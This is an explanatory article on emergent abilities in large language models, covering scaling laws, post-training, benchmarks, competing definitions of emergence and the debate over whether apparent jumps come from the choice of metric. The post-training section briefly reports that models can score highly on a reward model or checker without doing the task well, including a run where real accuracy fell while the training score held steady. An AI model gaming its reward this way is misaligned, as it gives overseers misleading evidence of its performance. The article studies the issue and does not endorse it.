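# Emergent abilities of large language models and their transfer to new tasks

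## How language models are trained, prompted and tested

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by running a very large body of writing through a neural network and adjusting the network until it is good at predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use them to translate, write code, sit exams and prove theorems, although nobody programmed these skills individually. Some abilities are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called these "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. How far such abilities transfer to unfamiliar tasks matters because people now give these models work that no test has covered.

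### Tokens and prediction

Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens rather than ten letters.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Barolo's illustration, after the words "The study found that", "participants" might get 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. To write a sentence, the software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong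 one on the next.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had about 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. During training, a program compares the model's probabilities at each position with the token that follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. Developers repeat this process over trillions of tokens in a stage called pre-training.

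Learning to predict text teaches a language model more than spelling and grammar. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains why, using translation as an example. The web pages that OpenAI collected for GPT-2 included sentences in which a French phrase appears next to its English meaning. A network that can translate will predict the end of such a sentence better than one that cannot, so training pushes the parameters towards translation even though no developer set it as a goal. GPT-2 learned to answer some factual questions in a similar way, but it performed poorly. It answered about 4% of the whole test correctly, and about 63% of the 1% of questions where its confidence was highest.

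The translation case also shows that people use the phrase "abilities nobody trained for" loosely. The training data contained examples of translation, even though no one deliberately trained for it.

### Loss and scale

The usual measure of progress in pre-training is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For a text of n tokens it is

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(correct token | all the tokens before it).

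A model that gives the correct token a probability of 50% incurs a loss of 0.69 at that position. At 8% the loss is 2.53, and at 100% it would be zero. Barolo calls this loss the model's "surprise" at the actual next token, which is a fair metaphor for the negative natural logarithm of the token's probability.

Loss falls smoothly with scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and plotted their loss against the number of parameters N. The points followed a power law, L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95). Hanada calculates that halving the loss takes roughly 10,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found similar curves for the amount of data and computation,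 some holding over more than seven orders of magnitude, but the shape of the network hardly affected the loss. Because the curves are so regular, a developer can train small models cheaply and use them to forecast the loss of an expensive one.

Running a model with N parameters on one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters during training takes about 4N more. Training therefore takes roughly 6N operations per token, or 6 × N × D for a data set of D tokens. Wei and colleagues list GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 operations, which by this formula implies about 300 billion tokens of text.

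"Scale" can thus mean parameters, data or computation, and a model can be larger by one measure but not by another. Hanada gives the example of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both used the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text. Researchers who report that an ability appears "in larger models" therefore need to specify which measure they mean.

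The curves flatten as the loss approaches a minimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the more general form L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α, where C is any of the three measures of scale and L∞ is that minimum, which scaling cannot lower. Because α is small, a huge increase in computation reduces the loss only modestly.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues also measured the loss on kinds of text that differed from the training set, such as books and Wikipedia articles. This loss was higher than the loss on familiar text by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell together. Better prediction therefore carried over, at least from one kind of English prose to another. But loss is an average over every sort of sentence, so a developer cannot tell from its steady fall whether or when a model will begin to add three-digit numbers correctly.

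### Training after pre-training

Pre-training produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. When asked for the capital of France, it may respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in its training text (Verma, 2026, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a real example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, supplied the right name but continued with text about plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave George W. Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped.

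Developers get from one behaviour to the other in several ways, under the general name of post-training.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, and continue training the model on them with the same next-token prediction as before. The model learns the form of a good answer, but Verma points out that because it learns by imitation, it can at best match whoever wrote the demonstrations.

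Instruction tuning applies this method to a wide mixture of tasks, each phrased as an instruction, in the hope that the model will also follow instructions it has not practised. The original project drew on 62 data sets, with up to 30,000 examples from each. A later one, LIMA, tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and still got good responses. LIMA proposed that nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training and that a little tuning is enough to bring it out.

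Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations. The model generates responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, so what the model learns depends heavily on the scorer.

In training with human feedback, people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r, such that the predicted probability of people preferring response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is about 73%. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. Because the reward model only approximates human preferences, a response can score well without being good.

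With verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or running tests on code. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with two such rules, one rewarding correct answers and the other rewarding the required format. During training, the model's responses grew longer and its answers improved. Flattery does not affect the program's score, but the program can still check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

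It is unclear how much new ability this last kind of training creates. In Verma's tests, it raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by about two percentage points but lowered the share solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. The model produced its better solutions more often, but the range of problems it could solve did not widen. These were small runs on a few processors, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

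The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, finds that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from size alone. This makes it harder to claim that a model has an ability it was not trained for. If a recent model does well at competition mathematics, its developers may have rewarded it for solving such problems during post-training.

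### Prompts and chains of thought

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. It can be a puzzle, such as this one from Hanada's notes: Five apples cost $15. Someone buys six apples and two oranges, pays $50 and gets $20 back. What does one orange cost?

A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and perhaps an instruction. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples of the same kind before the question. Researchers call few-shot prompting in-context learning, although the model's parameters do not change and the examples are only text for it to continue.

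A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In February 2025 Hanada gave ChatGPT the puzzle and told it to skip the reasoning, and it wrongly answered $5. When asked to explain its reasoning, it wrote that six apples at $3 each cost $18, which left $12 of the customer's $30 for two oranges, so one orange cost $6. The model predicts each line from the text so far, including the reasoning it has already written, so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation in a single prediction.

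The exact wording of a prompt can greatly affect accuracy. Hanada reproduces an experiment on arithmetic word problems that changed only the phrase after the question. With no added phrase, accuracy was 17.7%. Adding "Let's think" raised it to 57.5%, and "Let's think about this logically" raised it to 74.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. A score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a low score does not prove that the model lacks the ability. Models released since late 2024 often write a chain of thought unprompted because they were trained to do so with reinforcement learning. Developers call these reasoning models.

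### Benchmarks and scores

Researchers compare language models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule, called a metric, for turning a model's outputs into a score. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including history and law.

Any score on such a test needs to be compared with chance level, the score expected from random guessing. Chance level is 25% for questions with four options, 50% for questions with two, and close to zero for questions that require a written number or sentence. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions will get 25 right on average, but 21 or 29 would not be unusual, so a score of 28% on a test that short is only weak evidence that a model does better than guessing.

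Researchers can mark a multiple-choice question by having the model write a reply and looking for the chosen letter. They can also compare the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D, or to the full text of each option. Lambert notes that the second method is more common for base models, which have not learned to answer in a set format.

In exact-match scoring, the model writes its own answer and a program compares it with a stored one. If the stored answer to the fruit puzzle is "6", a response of "5" fails, and "six dollars" may also fail if the matching rule does not allow for it. Lambert warns that scores can fall sharply when the expected format differs from the one a model normally uses. The method also gives no credit for nearly correct answers, which Wei and colleagues note can hide gradual improvement on long answers.

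A legal memo or a piece of medical advice usually has no single correct version to compare a response against. Researchers can instead use a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and have a human or another language model decide which criteria the response meets. A rubric for the fruit puzzle could award a point for finding the price of an apple even if the final answer was wrong. Rubrics make it possible to score open-ended work, but the scores depend on the grader. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, used language models as graders while training other models on medical, legal and financial tasks. The graders that agreed most closely with an expensive reference grader did not consistently produce the best models.

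Small differences between models' scores may not be meaningful under any of these rules. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 team found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of its post-training tests, even with the set-up held constant. Changing the prompt can shift a score by more than that. Old benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, and the questions they still get wrong are often mislabelled.

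### From good scores to new tasks

People often use results like these to predict that a model which does well on common tasks will also do well on new ones. They reason that large models acquire abilities nobody trained them for, and that these abilities are useful for many tasks, as the ability to pick up a rule from examples in the prompt seems to be.

Each step of this argument needs its own evidence. Showing that an ability arose without training requires comparing models of different scale under a fair metric and checking what the training contained. Wei and colleagues could say that pre-training did not explicitly include their few-shot tasks. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because training data can contain examples of a task that nobody deliberately included, as GPT-2's did with French phrases.

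Even if a model has an ability it was not trained for, that ability might be useful only for one narrow purpose. A model with high scores on twenty benchmarks could be using a single ability on all of them, or it could have been trained separately for each, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which. To find out, researchers need to study how scores vary together across models, and to train a model on one task and test it on another.

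Testing the forecast about new tasks requires tasks that are actually new and enough attempts to show how often the model fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

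## What "emergent ability" means

Researchers use the phrase "emergent ability" in at least five senses, and an ability can be emergent in one sense but not in another. Some mean that larger models have the ability and smaller ones lack it. Others mean that nobody could have predicted the ability from smaller models, that it appears once the pre-training loss falls far enough, or that nobody trained the model for it. Complexity scientists use a stricter sense, in which the network must have reorganised itself so that a new, shorter description explains what it does.

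### Anderson's "More Is Different"

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the term to George Henry Lewes in 1877. The physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" did the most to establish it in modern science. Anderson argued that knowing how a few particles behave is not enough to work out how a very large number will behave, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that his examples ranged from superconductivity to molecular biology, and that he thought each level needs its own theories.

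Wei and colleagues cite Anderson but adapt a looser definition from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt: emergence is a qualitative change in behaviour that results from a quantitative change in a system. In their paper, the quantity is scale and the behaviour is a score on a task. Their definition omits Anderson's point about new theories, and complexity scientists later objected to the omission.

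### Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones

In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For a task set by a few-shot prompt, they looked for scores near chance up to some scale and well above chance after it. They also counted a technique, such as chain-of-thought prompting, as emergent if it gave no benefit or did harm until the model was large enough. This definition caught on, and *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of the 2022 paper.

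Most of the cases came from results that other teams had already published for model families such as GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. The largest source was BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of these by hand into tasks that improved smoothly, tasks that emerged and tasks on which every model stayed at chance. About 40 fitted none of these groups, some because they had too few questions. "Near chance" is a judgement, so two of the team sorted the tasks together and labelled a task emergent only when they were confident. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task emerged. For example, "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, while "modified arithmetic" emerged.

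Wei later published a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. BIG-Bench supplies 67 of the entries and MMLU another 51. The MMLU entries are exam subjects, so high school macroeconomics and high school microeconomics count as two abilities. An "ability" on this list is usually an above-chance score on a named test, and nobody has shown that the 137 entries are separate skills.

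These abilities appeared at scales ranging from 40 million to 540 billion parameters. A LaMDA model with only 40 million parameters benefited from training to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit sums. In Wei and colleagues' table, three-digit addition and subtraction emerge in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion. Chain of thought starts to help with maths word problems at 68 billion parameters, in LaMDA. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance in the one-shot setting on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was at fault, but PaLM, with a broadly similar design, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

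These thresholds are less exact than they look, because each is the size of the smallest model tested that did noticeably better than chance. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gives scores for eight sizes of the model. With examples in the prompt, accuracy on three-digit addition was 0.9% at 6.7 billion parameters, 8.4% at 13 billion (the "threshold") and about 80% at 175 billion. OpenAI tested no size between the last two, so the scores don't show where most of the rise took place or how steep it was.

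Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability", and that better data, model designs or training methods can lower it. In their examples, GPT-3 rose above chance on one BIG-Bench arithmetic test at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA did so only at 68 billion. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, but GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not. Instruction tuning at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design.

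The thresholds have moved further since then. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, without instruction tuning, answered every simple addition problem in its tests correctly, although it is smaller than the GPT-3 model that scored 8.4% on three-digit sums. The number of parameters needed has fallen, but the amount of computation may not have, because developers now train small models on far more text.

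### Unpredictable from smaller models

Wei and colleagues move from "absent in smaller models" to "cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models", which is a stronger claim. Extrapolating from chance-level scores only gives more chance-level scores, but a forecaster may have other measurements. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues looked at six BIG-Bench tasks on which small LaMDA models scored near chance, and found that the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving. Even so, the authors could not use the loss to predict when the scores would rise.

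Whether an ability is unpredictable therefore depends on what the forecaster measures and knows, and a better forecasting method could make it predictable without changing the model. The forecaster doesn't affect whether smaller models lack the ability, but the way the task is scored does. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of the apparent jumps in ability.

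Writers often add that the ability must appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly beyond a threshold, but notes that researchers dispute the suddenness. The basic 2022 definition doesn't require it. If small models score at chance and the largest score 90%, the ability meets that definition even if scores rise gradually in between.

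### Below a threshold of pre-training loss

If the threshold moves whenever developers change the data, then size may be the wrong thing to measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, proposed pre-training loss instead. They pointed out that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters and less computation. On their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. As a formula:

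performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise.

Here L is the pre-training loss and η is the threshold. The function f rises as the loss falls, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.

The older, size-based thresholds follow from the loss threshold η. For a fixed amount of training text, the scaling curve for the number of parameters N is L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ and α are constants and L∞ is the minimum loss. Setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives the minimum number of parameters, N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). With more text, a model of a given size reaches a lower loss, so a smaller model can get below η.

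To test the idea, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and measured their performance on 12 data sets at regular points during training. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three models fell on the same curves. On eight of the data sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 11%. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exams), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (maths word problems, which the models answered with a chain of thought). The team also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens, and these stayed close to chance on the same four tests.

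This is good evidence that loss tracks abilities better than size does, at least among models that share their training data. Du and colleagues ruled out one simple objection by checking the probability that the models gave to the correct option, which also stayed flat until the threshold. They also point out that the losses of models trained on different text aren't directly comparable, so the threshold of 2.2 applies only to their own models.

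Two models with nearly equal loss can have different abilities if they were trained on different text. Berti and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training Llama 2 7B in Basque, once with Basque text only and once with 20% English mixed in. The two versions reached almost the same loss on new Basque text. During training, however, the mixed version's score on multiple-choice tests jumped by eight points, while the Basque-only version made no such jump. Within the first 2,000 training steps, the Basque-only version had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues call this a direct contradiction of the loss-based account. That seems too strong, because Du and colleagues made their claim for a fixed body of text and these two models were trained on different mixtures. Pre-training loss also doesn't reflect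 what a model learns in post-training.

### Never explicitly trained for

Many writers call an ability emergent because nobody trained the model for it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) found this usage in studies of numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning. This definition doesn't require comparing small and large models, so it can be applied to a single model. It also excludes some of the original cases. Instruction following is on the 2022 list because instruction tuning helped only large models, but instruction tuning explicitly trains models to follow instructions.

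It is hard to establish what a model's training text contained. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in its test and found only 17. Many of the model's wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling a stored answer. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, "a + b =" and "a plus b", so it may have missed some. It shows that GPT-3 had not seen most of the test sums, but the model could still have seen other worked additions, since a large sample of the web contains many. Some researchers attribute many emergent abilities to in-context learning.

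### The complexity-science sense

Krakauer and colleagues argue that all these usages miss what scientists normally mean by emergence. They give the example of a fluid, which one can describe by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule or by using a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. The second description is far shorter and still predicts what the fluid will do without the molecular detail. Emergence, in this sense, is the appearance of such a description, and it need not be abrupt. To show emergence in a language model, a researcher would have to find a small number of internal variables that explain its behaviour without reference to its billions of individual parameters.

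They give five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
- Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
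- Novel bases: the system finds a set of basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, with which it encodes regularities.
- Generalisation: the system can use capabilities that arose from one task to solve different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two ways complex behaviour can arise. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce a complex whole. A quartz crystal, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are arranged, without any design or training. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes its structure from a complicated environment, as brains and economies do. Language models belong to this second category because training adjusts every parameter to fit an enormous amount of human writing. Surprising behaviour in a language model is therefore weaker evidence of emergence, since training may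 have built it piece by piece. For this reason, they want evidence from inside the network as well as test scores.

They judged the evidence incomplete for every claim they reviewed. One of the more promising cases was OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside the model. A later study suggested that this was a large collection of separate rules of thumb, which would be a much less compact description.

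Studies of how models do arithmetic internally have also had mixed results. *Modular Arithmetic* reports separate pathways for different digit positions, even in models that read a number like 147 as one token, which looks like a simple, general method. But *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that a smaller model, Gemma-2-2b, had not learned general rules for adding two numbers. The best evidence so far may concern abstract patterns, such as continuing a sequence of the form ABA. According to Berti and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a three-stage mechanism in several model families that turns tokens into abstract symbols, works out the pattern and turns the result back into tokens. Older GPT-2 models had no robust version of the first stage and did badly on the task. Berti and colleagues add that researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 listed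 abilities in this way.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues would call an ability that passes this test only an emergent capability. They reserve "emergent intelligence" for a system that uses a few compact ideas to solve a broad range of problems, adjusting them slightly for each one. Physicists do this when they apply the inverse square law to gravity, electric charge and sound.

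Krakauer and colleagues use a calculator as an example of capability without intelligence. It contains many efficient methods and has long been better than people at arithmetic. But its designers put in every method, and it can't draw an analogy between two of them or modify one to do something new. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that a language model is more like a huge collection of calculators than like a mathematician, though in 2025 they argued only that emergent intelligence in these models was unproven and did not claim it was impossible.

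Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that most people would fail this standard too. In a well-known experiment, people read a story in which a general splits up an army and attacks a fortress from several directions. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it, a problem with the same solution. Only 3 of 15 solved it without being told that the story was relevant. Expertise is often just as narrow. Radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a picture, and neurologists do poorly on heart cases. Kilov concludes that a machine made of millions of narrow skills could count as generally intelligent.

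This is a fair objection to how Krakauer and colleagues use the word "intelligence", but it doesn't help predict how a model will do on an unfamiliar task. A collection of narrow skills works well on the tasks it covers, and Kilov's own evidence suggests that such skills transfer poorly to other tasks.

### Three examples

The table applies the five senses to three-digit addition in GPT-3, chain of thought on maths word problems, and a pocket calculator.

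| Sense of "emergent" | Three-digit addition | Chain of thought | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones | Yes: 0.9% correct at 6.7 billion parameters, about 80% at 175 billion | Yes: it helped LaMDA only from 68 billion parameters | No: there is no series of smaller models that lack the ability |
| Unpredictable from smaller models | Yes from accuracy alone; disputed for other metrics | Yes from accuracy alone, since small models gained nothing from it | No: its designers knew what it would do |
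| Appears below a threshold of pre-training loss | Yes within the GPT-3 family | Yes for solving word problems with it, at a loss of about 2.2 in one set of models | Does not apply: it has no pre-training |
| Never explicitly trained for | Probably, though the training text must have included other sums | Yes for the models of 2022; no for reasoning models, which developers train to do it | No: engineers built it in |
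| New compressed internal description | Unsettled: studies of later models disagree | Not established | No: it has a compact description, but by design |

Addition counts as emergent in the loss-based sense because OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text. The larger models therefore have a lower loss, so a threshold in size is also a threshold in loss. The size-based and loss-based senses give different results only when models are trained on different amounts or kinds of text.

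### What the definitions imply about transfer

None of the first four senses implies that an emergent ability will help with any other task. Three of them describe how the score on one task changes with scale or loss, or how predictable that change is. A model's ability to add three-digit numbers could be emergent in all three senses even if the model failed at every other task.

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, but only about 25% of four-digit ones and 10% of five-digit ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a similar contrast for word puzzles. The largest model removed stray characters inserted into a word about 67% of the time, but correctly reversed the letters of a word less than 1% of the time.

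The definition "never explicitly trained for" comes closest to implying transfer. If a model can do a task that was absent from its training, something it learned elsewhere must have carried over. But this doesn't show whether the new ability will transfer to other tasks. The inference also depends on the task being absent from training, and addition was almost certainly present.

In the complexity-science sense, generalisation is one of the five conditions, but a system can qualify by meeting others. For example, OthelloGPT could have a compact internal model of the board and still be no use for chess. Only the definition of emergent intelligence requires generalisation. Researchers therefore can't use that label to predict transfer, because they have to show that a model solves a broad range of problems with the same few ideas before the label applies.

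## Whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts that many researchers took the 2022 results to mean that nobody can forecast which abilities a larger model will have. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the models. By "emergent" they meant a sharp and unpredictable change in a model family's outputs on a task as scale increases. This is narrower than the basic 2022 definition, so their argument is only about suddenness.

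### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Suppose that, within a model family, the loss on each token of a correct answer follows a power-law scaling curve, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The probability p that a model gives the correct token is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly towards 1 as the models grow.

Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the model scores a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is

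exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L.

A scorer could instead count the wrong tokens, which number L × (1 − p) on average. The table gives this average for a five-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Loss per token | Exact match (p^5) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

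When per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes less than half as many token errors but still fails two questions in three. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 is half as large an improvement, yet it more than doubles the exact-match score. The effect is larger for longer answers. With 20 tokens, a model at p = 0.8 gets about 1% of answers right, and one at p = 0.99 gets 82%.

Errors are not independent, since a model that fails to carry a 1 may get several digits wrong at once. Schaeffer and colleagues admit this and offer the formula as an approximation.

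Small tests can also make abilities seem to appear more suddenly than they do. A model with a 0.3 probability of getting each token right gets about one five-token answer in 400 right. On a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero and seem to lack the ability entirely. Gaps between the model sizes tested have a similar effect, because a curve with few points at the large end may look steeper than it is.

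Multiple-choice questions also have a threshold, even though the model doesn't have to get a string of tokens right. A model that gives the correct one of two options a probability of 49% gets no credit, and at 51% it gets full credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that if a test reports only whether a hidden score has passed some threshold, the result can jump from 0 to 1 while the hidden score changes continuously. The Brier score has no such threshold. For two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct option, so in this example it would fall only from 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better).

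### Testing the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They used the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered the public at the time, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. When answers were scored by exact match, accuracy on those with four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply with model size. The team then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. On this measure, the models improved steadily with size. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance by exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if a model gets each token right with probability p and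 all L tokens right with probability p^L.

Berti and colleagues find these plots unconvincing. They point out that the plot with extra test questions uses a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a steep rise look gentle. Accuracy on the longer answers still rose from under 10% to nearly 100% as the models grew from about 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. They add that the team compared its formula with the data by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests. With only four models, it is hard to say whether any curve is smooth.

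The second test used BIG-Bench, which scores many of its tasks by several metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if an ability really appeared suddenly, every reasonable metric would show it. They measured jumps with an "emergence score", which divides the range of a model family's scores by the median step from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the cases of emergence that Wei had labelled by hand came from two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Schaeffer and colleagues then used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had jumped by multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared.

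The 92% figure is limited evidence, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use one of those two metrics, most emergent cases will too, whatever the cause. Berti and colleagues add that the team counted only emergence scores above 100, a very strict standard. For example, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a score of only 8.5. The LaMDA check covered three tasks, and one of them showed no jump under the original metric either.

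For the third test, the team tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and found that the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with transformers that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for sequences in which the model classified every image correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can produce an apparent jump, but not that it did so in any particular language model.

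The publicity made stronger claims than the paper. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer says of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some reported ones appear to be mirages.

### Jumps that a new metric does not remove

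Wei and colleagues had raised part of this argument in 2022. They acknowledged that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, but pointed out that performance also jumps on classification tasks such as Word in Context, where the answer is a single choice.

The threshold in multiple-choice scoring only partly explains why benchmark scores jump. It explains why the score on one question flips from 0 to 1. But a benchmark score is an average over hundreds or thousands of questions, and if these flip at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. The threshold doesn't explain why many questions would flip at about the same size, which is necessary for the average to jump.

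Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the jump in MMLU scores to models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. A model that hasn't learned to pick one of the listed options fails on both history and law, and once it learns this, its scores on both can rise together. If this explanation is right, the model really does change, but the change is much less impressive than suddenly learning all 57 MMLU subjects.

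Continuous metrics can mislead as well. On three classification tasks, Wei and colleagues saw the loss on the correct answers improve before accuracy did. But the loss on the wrong answers fell too, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at a certain scale, and accuracy then rose substantially. The Brier score has the same weakness. A model that guesses at random between two options with 99% confidence gets an average Brier score of 0.49, while one that always gives each option 50% gets 0.25. The second score is much better, although neither model can do the task. Smooth improvement on such a metric is therefore weak evidence that the ability was growing, unless someone checks that the model is also getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Du and colleagues' loss thresholds are harder to dismiss, since in their models the probability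 of the correct option also stayed flat before it rose.

Other jumps still appear under metrics that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues list four tasks: modified arithmetic, naming chemical elements, translating French into English, and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Many of these results rely on BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a model's text with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that these two metrics can themselves produce sharp jumps. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching runs of one, two, three and four tokens, so a text with no matching run of four scores zero. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting four in a row right is about p^4. BLEU can therefore make steady improvement look sudden, as metrics without partial credit do, but over four tokens instead of a whole answer.

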